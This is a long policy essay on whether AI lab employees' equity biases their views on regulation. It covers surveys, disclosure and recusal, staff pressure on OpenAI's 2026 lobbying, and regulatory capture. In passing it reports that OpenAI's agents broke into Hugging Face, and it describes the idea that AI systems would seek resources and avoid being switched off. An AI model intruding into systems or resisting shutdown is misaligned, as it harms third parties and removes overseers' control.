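### Surveys of AI researchers

If working at an AI company changes judgment, researchers in industry should assess risk differently from those in universities. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Baobao Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides an older baseline. It surveyed 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 17% of those contacted. About 68% of respondents thought AI safety deserved higher priority. Respondents reported moderate trust in most Western technology companies and more in scientific and international organisations.

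Pew Research Center (2025) makes the clearest recent comparison between sectors. Between August and October 2024 it surveyed 1,013 people living in the US who had presented or published at AI conferences. The response rate was 12%. Two-thirds worked at universities and 21%, or about 210 people, at private companies. Pew asked how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly:

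| Share of AI experts who | University | Private company |
|---|---|---|
| Have little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |
| Expect AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 55% | 63% |
| Expect it to be negative | 17% | 10% |
| Feel more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% |
| Think AI is more likely to harm them personally | 16% | 11% |

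The gap in confidence is far larger than the others. With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about eight points, so the 21-point difference is probably real among the people who answered. The two groups held similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, so company employees seem to trust companies more without being more cynical about the state, as one would expect if they were loyal to their employers. But people who trust companies may also be more willing to work for them. And Pew's "private company" could be a bank that uses AI, so the figures are weak evidence about frontier labs in particular.

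Lab staff may, however, take the most extreme risks more seriously than academics do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, in August and September 2025. They asked whether AI systems might start doing AI research themselves and so improve faster and faster. All seven participants from frontier labs had thought seriously about this and discussed it regularly at work, with encouragement from their leaders. Academics were more sceptical, and one said that raising the subject in a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

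This conflicts with the expectation that shareholders will play down danger. It makes more sense if an estimate of risk combines how powerful AI will become with how well its developers will control it. Equity gives staff a reason to overestimate both, because powerful AI would make the company valuable and good control would make it safe to keep working there. An employee biased in both ways would describe AI as a historic danger and still trust her own lab to handle it. That would fit both the Pew survey and the interviews, although they mostly covered different kinds of employees.

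Interviewees offered other explanations. Some at the labs said that "deep believers" often move there from academia, which is a selection effect. Others said that lab staff had watched arguments against rapid progress fail one after another in their work. Sceptics replied that labs depend on investors and so have reason to exaggerate. Four former lab researchers had mixed views on how clear the path to automated research was, but four people are too few to show whether leaving a lab changes opinions.

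Differences in knowledge also make it harder to compare lab staff with professors. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. If lab staff hear these arguments more often than professors do, they might worry more for that reason, regardless of their financial stake.

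Interview participants also disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers if an AI system crossed them. But almost all favoured measures to make the labs more transparent. Pew's experts, as a group, more often feared that the government would regulate too little than too much. Neither result suggests that industry researchers are solidly against regulation.

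Training data is a better subject for detecting self-interest, because permission to use other people's work without paying is worth a great deal to AI companies. In summer 2024, a University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries (*Visions, values, voices*, 2025). According to Tech Brew (2025), a quarter of those in industry thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics agreed with the public and were even more likely to want companies to get explicit permission from creators. Industry researchers differed from the public in the direction that financial self-interest would predict, but only by five points.

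*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found a much wider gap on a similar question. About 31% of the AI practitioners surveyed, but only 4% of the public, accepted training on copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may have a conflict of interest, since easier access to data could bring them higher pay or faster promotion. But their analysis combined academics and industry staff into one group of 76, so it can't show whether company employees differ from professors. They also recruited through university email lists, social media and personal contacts. The larger London survey is therefore the better guide.

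The London team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threats were not the main answer. An open question tends to bring out whatever is already on people's minds, so someone might answer "misinformation" and still put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate, which is a reason not to treat lab executives as spokespeople for the field.

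Frontier labs employ only a small share of AI researchers, so general surveys reach few of their staff. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in AI risk, nine of whom said they worked at a frontier AI company. None of these surveys recorded how much equity a person held, so researchers can use them to compare employers, but not to compare an engineer who owns $10 million of shares with a colleague who owns none.

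### Shareholders who favour regulation

Holding equity does not always lead staff to oppose safety rules. Some of the staff who supported SB 1047 in 2024 almost certainly held shares in their employers, as did many who backed the 2026 petition for "pacing the frontier".

Owning shares could still make staff less likely to support a bill, even if most of them support it. Suppose that 70% of a lab's staff would support a bill if they owned no shares, and that owning them reduces this to 55%. A majority would still favour the bill, but equity would have changed the minds of 15% of the staff. Measuring this effect requires knowing what the same people would have thought without the shares, which a list of supporters doesn't show.

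Shareholders who support safety legislation may simply be worried about AI. That is the most natural explanation for why some OpenAI engineers backed SB 1047 against their employer's opposition, because they took some risk for a bill that offered them little personal gain. But people can be sincere and biased at once. A shareholder might sincerely want regulation and also believe that the version her company can accept is the right one.

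Shareholders may also favour rules that hurt competitors more than their own company. If so, they should support expensive duties that apply to everyone and oppose exemptions for small developers. SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models, so this motive poorly explains support for it. The motive is more plausible for executives and lobbyists, who negotiate the details of a bill, than for engineers who sign a statement of support.

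Some statements of support for AI safeguards may carry no risk or commitment for the speaker. Greg Brockman has called for safeguards while helping to fund a super PAC that opposes many of them. A petition for a slower pace contains no enforceable clause, so a shareholder can sign it without expecting to lose money. Support is harder to dismiss when it is for a particular bill on a governor's desk, or when it continues after a lobbyist has explained what the bill would cost.

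Finally, the staff who supported SB 1047 may be unusual, which is compatible with all the other readings. Their support could be entirely sincere and still give a legislator no evidence about the typical shareholder.

Sincere concern seems the most likely explanation when junior and mid-level staff back a specific bill that their employer opposes. General calls for regulation from executives are much weaker evidence of sincere concern, because executives risk little by making them and the calls might even help the company.

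### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would follow the same people before and after they could sell their shares. Anthropic's public offering offers a chance to do this, because the lock-up on most employees' shares ends in stages, the last by mid-May 2027. An independent university team could question staff before and after each stage, with a guarantee that the company would never see individual answers.

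The team would compare people by when they were allowed to sell, not by whether they sold, because those who sell first may already have been more worried about the company. OpenAI's staff could serve as a comparison group, since most of them cannot sell during the same months. The estimated effect of being free to sell would be the change in opinion at Anthropic minus the change at OpenAI. An incident that worried everyone should affect both groups and so cancel out. A tender offer at OpenAI during the study would spoil the comparison, and so would a scandal at only one of the companies.

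Each participant would privately estimate the probability of events that will be settled within a year, such as a lab reporting a critical safety incident to California, and would rate the same few draft clauses each time. The team would record participants' shareholdings and public statements. If people were deliberately protecting their own interests, their public statements would become franker while their private answers stayed the same. If the bias were unconscious, their private answers would change too. If selection explained the pattern, individuals' views wouldn't change, but the average opinion at the company would shift as people joined and left.

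To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change, the study would need about 940 people from each company, assuming that half the staff support a clause and that a person's answers in the two rounds have a correlation of 0.7. For a ten-point change, 235 would be enough. A company of Anthropic's size could provide the larger number only if managers didn't discourage people from taking part.

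A negative result might not mean that a financial stake has no effect on judgment. Staff know the sale dates in advance and may start to feel less dependent on the company months before they sell. They also keep their jobs after selling, and the experiment with buyers' and sellers' agents suggests that the job might matter more than the shares. The team could test for this by also following people who leave the company.

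A quicker experiment would take an afternoon and could start right away, since it wouldn't depend on when staff sell their equity. Researchers could ask lab staff to rate a rule requiring outside audits, telling half that it applied to AI developers and half that it applied to drug companies. If staff rated the rule as less reasonable for their own industry than outsiders did, they would show the kind of bias that Loewenstein's team found in doctors. The experiment would not reveal whether equity caused the bias.

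### Disclosure, recusal and divestment

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. For lab staff, this would mean telling a legislator, at a hearing or in a letter, that they own shares in a company the bill would affect.

Disclosing an adviser's financial stake can make the advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins after hearing from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers whose pay depended on the volunteers' accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20 when the volunteers didn't know of this incentive, and about $24 when they did. The volunteers who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough, and guesses rose from roughly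 $17 without disclosure to $18 with it. Cain and colleagues conclude that disclosure made advisers feel morally free to exaggerate and gave them a strategic reason to do so.

Disclosure has worked better in other experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these are unrealistic because they make it obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Disclosure would help less against unconscious bias, because the adviser believes her own advice and sounds sincere. The volunteers with the coin jar could also work out that the advice was too high, whereas a legislator who learns that a witness owns $5 million of Anthropic shares can't easily tell which way to adjust, since a safety rule could raise or lower the shares' value.

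Disclosure is still worth having, mainly because it would let researchers study the link between holdings and opinions, and let journalists check whether witnesses had described their interests accurately. It would be most useful if staff gave the approximate size of their holdings and said when they could sell, because saying only that they own shares wouldn't distinguish them from nearly all their colleagues.

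Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision in which one has an interest, works best when someone else can make the decision equally well. If a state appointed a panel to decide which models need outside testing, lab staff could explain the technical facts and leave the room before the vote. Excluding them entirely would deprive the panel of knowledge that few outsiders have. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Loewenstein similarly thought that doctors and financial planners should help draft the policies that govern them. Recusal is harder within a lab, because nearly everyone who understands a new model well enough to judge whether it is safe to release also owns shares in the company releasing it.

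Selling the shares removes the financial interest itself. Don Moore favoured this approach in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, saying that "the real problems are the conflicts themselves". US conflict-of-interest law generally bars federal officials from working on matters that affect companies in which they hold more than a small amount of stock, so a lab researcher who takes a government post on AI has to sell or stay out of much of the work. The same rule would be hard to apply to people who still work at labs, because many of them can't sell yet and a company that pays partly in shares would soon give them more.

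A lab could instead pay the staff who decide on releases entirely in cash, but this would be a modest improvement at best. Those staff would still have their colleagues, their loyalty to the company and their hope of promotion. In Moore's experiment, agents paid a fixed fee were biased even though they had no financial reason to be. Judgments from people outside the company would avoid more of this bias, as long as the company didn't choose those people or decide whether to rehire them.

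The bias can also be reduced without changing anyone's pay. In one of the negotiation experiments that Babcock and Loewenstein reviewed, some pairs of students listed the weaknesses in their own side's case before bargaining. Of these pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs that made no list. A legislative committee could similarly ask a lab's witnesses to submit the best evidence against their own position along with their testimony. Nobody seems to have tested this method on people with millions of dollars at stake.

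## How staff change their employer's position on a bill

A lab's lobbyists meet legislators far more often than its engineers do. Staff who want a different law may therefore achieve more by changing what the lobbyists ask for than by approaching legislators themselves.

### Why executives give way

Companies that build frontier models depend on a small number of researchers who are hard to replace and whom rivals would gladly hire. If a company takes a political position that angers these researchers, some become more likely to leave for a rival. Executives have to weigh that risk against the position's value to the company, and they may drop the position before anyone resigns.

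OpenAI's executives showed how much they feared losing researchers in June 2025, when Meta was recruiting them. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff he felt as if someone had "broken into our home and stolen something". He and Sam Altman were talking around the clock to people with offers, according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*. The episode didn't involve legislation, but a researcher who objected to a bill then would have been negotiating with managers who were already worried about losing staff.

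Suppose a company has 50 researchers, and losing any one of them would cost it $100 million in delayed work and recruitment. If the company's position on a bill makes each of them two percentage points more likely to leave, the expected cost is $100 million. If it has the same effect on 1,000 other staff, who cost $500,000 each to replace, the expected cost is only $10 million. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are similar, a few dozen researchers who are hard to replace have more influence over the company's lobbying than a thousand of their colleagues.

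The economist Albert Hirschman set out the general theory in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Complaints work better when managers believe that the people making them might leave. Loyal people stay longer before leaving, which gives them more time to complain. Managers may also take their threats to leave more seriously, knowing that they would prefer to stay.

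Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice when leaving is too easy, because the people who care most about an organisation's failings tend to leave first and those who remain complain less. He had noticed this in Nigeria, where the railway's most demanding customers switched to lorries and the railway, which could rely on public money, did not improve.

Anthropic's presence as an alternative employer can both strengthen and weaken staff pressure on OpenAI. A researcher who dislikes OpenAI's lobbying can credibly threaten to join Anthropic, whereas moving to Meta in protest against weak safety rules would make little sense. But the researchers with the strongest objections may already have left. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction, according to La Gaceta's *OpenAI está perdiendo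 empleados contra uno de sus mayores rivales*. For Google DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. These ratios show that engineers could leave for Anthropic, but many may have moved for the work or the shares rather than over policy.

The most successful threat by lab staff to quit was over their chief executive's dismissal rather than a bill. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and hundreds of employees and managers threatened to quit unless he returned. He was back within days (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*). Microsoft had offered to hire them all, so the board had to take the threat seriously. A planned sale of staff shares was also in doubt, so the staff were protecting their money as well as their chief executive. Their success doesn't show that they would take the same risk for a safety law.

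Most lab staff have much less bargaining power than elite researchers. Anthropic grew by about 1,000 people between November 2025 and late May 2026, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, so a popular lab can probably replace a junior engineer quickly. Most staff would also lose unvested equity if they left. Curi reports that elite researchers often have favourable vesting schedules, which makes their threats to leave more credible.

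Visas weaken the position of many foreign staff. An engineer on an H-1B work visa who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find another employer to sponsor her, change her immigration status or leave the United States. A rival lab would readily sponsor a famous researcher, but a recent graduate can't count on that.

This kind of influence depends on how scarce a person's skills are, not on how well she understands the law or how many colleagues agree with her, so a leading researcher who thinks all AI regulation is foolish could use it just as effectively.

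### OpenAI's changes of position in 2026

By February 2026, some OpenAI staff were uneasy about Greg Brockman's political donations. He and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future and pledged another $25 million for 2026. Brockman acknowledged the disagreement in an interview with WIRED and said the company had never had universal consensus, according to a summary in Attack of the Fanboy, *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*.

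In April OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have protected frontier developers from civil liability for catastrophes if they met some basic transparency requirements. These catastrophes included events that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, PPC Land reported. The bill's sponsor called it "an initiative of OpenAI". Anthropic supported a competing bill, SB 3261, which later became SB 315.

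OpenAI changed course in mid-May. In written testimony to the Illinois Senate, the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer disavowed the liability protection in SB 3444, saying that some people had taken OpenAI's silence on that provision as an endorsement. OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, which requires outside audits. This was apparently the first time it had backed such audits in a state bill, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*.

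Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI staff had told the company they were disappointed about SB 3444 before it changed its position. They also pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's links with the super PAC Leading the Future at a May meeting that one employee called tense. That meeting may have taken place after the Illinois testimony, so it is better evidence about OpenAI's later actions than about its change of position on the bill.

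On 1 June OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the super PAC Leading the Future. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had previewed the statement for staff. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI wrote that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and that it neither directed the super PAC nor had visibility into its operations. It also criticised advocacy groups that disguise paid campaigns as grassroots ones.

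OpenAI's statement that it was not responsible for the super PAC Leading the Future was useful to staff who talked to legislators themselves. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, had written that congressional offices routinely said "OpenAI wants" and then described what Leading the Future wanted. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at OpenAI, was glad that he and his colleagues could now show those offices a written denial.

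But the statement left out that Lehane had advised on the super PAC's creation. The director of the super PAC's sister nonprofit, Build American AI, had also told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his funders. OpenAI and the super PAC both deny that the company gave any money, and OpenAI says Lehane has no current involvement. Whoever is right, staff can only bargain over what they know about, and executives know far more about a company's political connections than researchers do.

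About ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He said he felt terrible that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become such a distraction "for people here". The New York Times made the message public on 30 September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

Leaked Slack messages also show staff warning managers that the affair was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ لضغوط* (2026). These warnings are the clearest sign that the risk of people leaving strengthened the staff's complaints, although warning that colleagues might leave is milder than threatening to quit.

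Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. According to Curi, OpenAI had also backed a California bill on independent auditing by the beginning of October, though only at the last moment.

### What caused the changes

Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI away from resisting regulation and the candidates who supported it, and towards working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had "a lot of debate" internally, but that its positions were ultimately driven by what it saw in its own technology and how quickly capabilities were advancing. Each side has reasons to favour its own account, since staff would like credit for the change and OpenAI, which is about to negotiate with governments and investors, would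 rather not admit that its employees can overrule it.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't fit the Illinois reversal well. In May the company said it had supported SB 3444 because the bill helped align state rules with emerging national standards, and a spokesperson called getting legislation right an iterative process. Those reasons have little to do with new capabilities. It is also hard to see what OpenAI could have learned about its models in about a month that made a liability shield acceptable in April but wrong in May.

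Safety incidents explain the later changes better than the earlier ones. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, after the Illinois testimony, the June statement and Brockman's message, but the attack may well have influenced the company's support for the California auditing bill. In August an expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's public support for California's existing safety law could help the company show regulators and investors that it cared about safety after the hack, and could also create an obstacle for competitors.

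The political situation had already begun to change in the spring. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed members of Congress, more than 30 of whom signed a bipartisan letter about AI and cybersecurity. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, whereas the Illinois House later approved SB 315 unanimously. SB 315 applies only to the largest developers and, according to Transformer, isn't especially burdensome. OpenAI therefore gave up a bill that would probably have failed and joined the winning side without taking on much of a burden. A company with no dissenting researchers might have done the same.

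Lehane also supported SB 315 because he wanted similar laws in several states to become the model for a federal one, an approach he called "reverse federalism". This fits what people close to the labs told Curi, that companies now see some regulation as inevitable and try to shape it instead of simply resisting.

The behaviour of other political groups helps somewhat to separate these causes. The American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, faced the same public mood as OpenAI and still opposed SB 315, so public opinion was evidently not enough to move everyone. But Leading the Future and Build American AI also softened their positions, though neither has scarce researchers who might leave for Anthropic. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* reports that Build American AI endorsed SB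 315 once it had passed the House, while objecting that audits could become politicised. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor. Both groups may have responded to political pressure of their own or followed OpenAI's lead.

Brockman's cancelled gift is the strongest case for staff influence, because he mentioned the effect on people at the company in his message. But the money was already late before the May meeting, since Leading the Future had said in February that it would arrive in the first quarter. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, credited pressure from progressives, saying "the pressure is working", according to Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC to which some OpenAI staff gave money, credited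 pressure from both inside and outside the company.

Staff pressure was probably a major cause of the June statement and the cancellation of the gift. Both addressed specific complaints, and neither required OpenAI to accept a legal duty. On SB 315, staff probably gave more leverage to people who already had good political reasons to switch positions. The evidence that staff caused OpenAI to support the California auditing bill is weak because it is mainly their own general claim.

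Dated internal records could largely settle whether staff changed OpenAI's position. If its global affairs team decided to drop the liability shield before staff complained, their complaints can't have caused that decision. Briefings for executives might show whether anyone discussed losing researchers, and exit interviews might show whether departing staff mentioned lobbying. Illinois legislators could say when OpenAI first told them it might support SB 315.

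OpenAI's future choices could also help show whether staff influence its positions. If it endorsed a bill that its researchers wanted but that would cost it a good deal and was unlikely to pass, neither public relations nor a belief that the bill would pass anyway would explain the decision very well. None of its changes of position in 2026 clearly met all of these conditions.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

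Anthropic's staff have had less reason to fight their company over bills. The company backed the stricter Illinois bill in April, while OpenAI was supporting the liability shield. Hiring may partly explain why staff and leadership agree, because Anthropic reportedly tests candidates' worldview and values during more than five rounds of interviews. People who share the leadership's opinions on regulation when they join don't need to threaten to leave. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's staff have little influence or so much that executives never propose anything staff would reject.

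Staff and their employers disagree about how fast to develop AI. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned in September, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that his warning was "what we've all been saying". Six people at the leading AI companies said some workers were urging top executives to pause development. Within days of the resignation, Dario Amodei publicly called for a slower pace. Staff may have influenced him, but he had argued for regulation well before then. Curi reports that researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon earlier in the year, though neither case concerned a bill.

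There is much less evidence about Google DeepMind and Meta. Staff at both companies joined the September discussions, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's call. But no other company is known to have dropped one bill and adopted a stricter one after staff complained, as OpenAI did. Employees of both companies publicly supported SB 1047 in 2024, but their employers continued to oppose it.

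Google and Meta may be harder for AI researchers to influence. Both have large advertising businesses and lobby on many subjects besides frontier models, so the people who set their policy have to consider more than what one research division wants. Quitting doesn't guarantee influence. SignalFire found that Meta had kept only 64% of the people it had hired in the previous two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 80% at Anthropic. If Meta's departing researchers say nothing about legislation, its executives have no reason to connect the departures with the company's lobbying.

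### The complaint from Washington

Some policymakers find companies with assertive staff hard to negotiate with. They told Curi that AI companies oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another. One source close to the Trump administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that people no longer saw it as a leader on policy. A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing to the voluntary safety accord it had signed with the president in September.

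The official's answer doesn't fully address the complaint, because signing a voluntary accord is easier than supporting a bill through months of amendments. A legislator who weakens a clause to win a company's support needs to know that the support will last. If researchers can force the company to withdraw it, she may have weakened the clause for nothing.

The political scientist Robert Putnam described a similar difficulty in negotiations between governments in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Negotiators must reach terms that people at home will accept, and the other side may doubt that they can get that approval. But a negotiator can also cite opposition at home to ask for more. OpenAI's lobbyists could tell a legislator, perhaps truthfully, that their own researchers would never accept a bill without outside audits.

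The source close to the administration may also have favored one side. President Trump has opposed strict rules, so someone who shares his view would regret seeing OpenAI endorse state safety laws. Supporters of SB 315 welcomed the change. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that backed the bill, called it "very good" that two frontier companies were endorsing outside audits.

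Staff pressure also can't explain why OpenAI initially backed the liability shield in SB 3444. Many employees apparently disliked that position, and about a month later the company had to explain itself to the Illinois Senate. It might have avoided the reversal if it had asked its researchers before endorsing the bill.

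## Expert advice to lawmakers and the risk of regulatory capture

Few legislators can judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities works, or how long a lab needs to investigate a security breach. They need outside advice, and the people who know most usually work for the companies the law would govern. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this makes AI especially prone to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

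*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts a definition from earlier research, under which regulatory capture requires that industry's influence on policymakers lead to policy that goes against the public interest. Advice from industry can therefore change a law without being capture. For example, the public may be better off if an engineer persuades a committee to drop an unworkable deadline.

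### Four accounts of capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries obtain favourable regulation, such as subsidies or protection from new competitors, by giving politicians votes and campaign money. Other voters rarely stop the exchange, because each of them loses too little to oppose it. On this theory, established labs should want licences that newcomers can't easily get. Employees would contribute to the exchange through their donations and benefit from it through their equity. Their technical knowledge would serve mainly as a respectable justification for rules the company already wants.

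*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, sets a higher standard of proof than most people who allege capture meet. Carpenter's test requires a defensible account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it and towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry sought the shift and did enough to cause it. A law matching a company's wishes isn't enough to prove capture, since legislators may have reached the same view on their own. Industries can also use their influence to weaken rules, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture. Employees are important witnesses because only insiders know what a company was trying to achieve, though outsiders can compare its letters with the statute.

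In a chapter of the same book, the legal scholar James Kwak used the term "cultural capture" for cases where officials side with the industry they regulate without being bribed. People tend to adopt the views of those they see as part of their own group, look up to or meet socially. Lab staff can influence officials this way without intending to. A congressional aide with a computer science degree may trust a well-known researcher because they trained in the same field, and may not want to look ignorant by questioning her.

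*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), by the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, describes how companies can gain control of a decision by supplying too much information. US agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and courts can overturn a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Long technical submissions therefore take up officials' time, and groups with small budgets can't keep up. Employees write much of this material, and an engineer whose manager asks her to list every problem with a draft may think she is only being thorough.

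Honest staff do little to prevent the kind of capture Kwak and Wagner describe, and a sincere expert may even be more persuasive than a cynical one.

### How staff knowledge reaches a bill

Advice probably has the most effect before a law is drafted. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that this stage may be the most important "because it fixes what [a draft] law looks like". Company representatives meet officials at dinners, private meetings and briefings, few of which leave a public record. In 2023, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry, and industry employed 85% of Washington's AI lobbyists. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

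Some AI lab staff design whole systems of regulation. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments set safety goals and license private regulators to enforce them. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. In 2024, Anthropic mentioned private regulators to California's governor as one possible way to make safety plans effective. The first version of California's SB 813, in 2025, contained a similar arrangement. The bill's drafters may not have gotten the idea from Clark, since other people were also promoting it.

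Once a draft is public, staff can comment on particular clauses or testify at hearings. A former congressional aide told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They offered both useful expertise and points that suited the company. A lab's scientists could do the same, and a legislator without her own technical advice would struggle to tell the two apart. Committees also hear from people who have resigned from labs.

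Many technical details never appear in the statute. A law may tell developers to follow recognised standards and leave a standards body to write them. Large companies can afford to send engineers to years of meetings, while a small charity may not be able to send anyone. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing the standards work.

People also take their knowledge with them when they move between government and industry. Cédric O, a former high-level official who co-founded the French AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from parts of the EU's AI Act. In Washington, Microsoft hired the top aide to the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and later became the only company with two representatives at his first forum on AI. The timing looks suspicious, but it doesn't show that Microsoft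 got the second seat because of the hire. The government can also benefit when people leave industry to work for it. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute appointed Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety.

In early 2024, some experts told Wei and colleagues that these moves weren't yet a major problem. Others expected them to increase once AI laws took effect, because companies would compete to hire whoever had written the rules.

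### What Anthropic changed in SB 1047

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, is an unusually well-documented case of lab advice, because Anthropic put its requests in writing and reviewed the result a month later. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if the legislature made all the amendments Anthropic proposed. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a developer for inadequate safety measures before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic preferred to make large developers publish a safety plan, with contents of their choosing, and share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

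The letter relied partly on what staff had learned at work. Anthropic's leaders had spent months refining the company's own safety policy but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company also argued from experience that a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would distract the people dealing with them. Legislators had no easy way to check either claim.

The bill left the committee in mid-August with many of the changes. The comparison below uses a second letter, which Anthropic (2024) sent to Newsom on 21 August, and Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

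| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Done, but another agency received some of its powers |
| Restrict enforcement before any harm | Partly done; the attorney general could still ask a court to intervene early |
| Let the quality of a safety plan count in deciding liability | Included |
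| Remove criminal penalties for false statements | Done; civil penalties remained |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | Not done |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud providers | Not done |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Not done |

Anthropic clearly had some influence. An earlier California Assembly committee analysis had proposed keeping the Frontier Model Division and placing it under a new board, so abolishing it was a change of direction. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. But he also said they addressed the concerns of other industry leaders and open-source developers, so Anthropic wasn't the only influence on them.

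Whether this was capture depends on whether the changes harmed the public. Ari Kagan, an AI entrepreneur who co-sponsored the bill, told CalMatters (2024) that abolishing the division weakened it, though he still wanted it to pass. Anthropic thought that officials who had never built frontier models might prescribe measures that didn't work. That worry was reasonable in 2024, but it could also justify leaving decisions to the labs indefinitely, since no state agency is likely to build a frontier model. But Anthropic told Newsom that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once people knew which practices worked best. Two years have now passed, and Anthropic's October 2026 draft bill would let a court block a model in narrow cases.

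The episode also shows how a company can use its staff's expertise to support requests that the staff might not make themselves. Anthropic wanted the bill to exclude contractors and protect only employees who reported false statements about a safety plan or failures to follow it. It argued that broader wording could encourage people to leak trade secrets for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. An engineer considering reporting some other danger would have had good reason to disagree.

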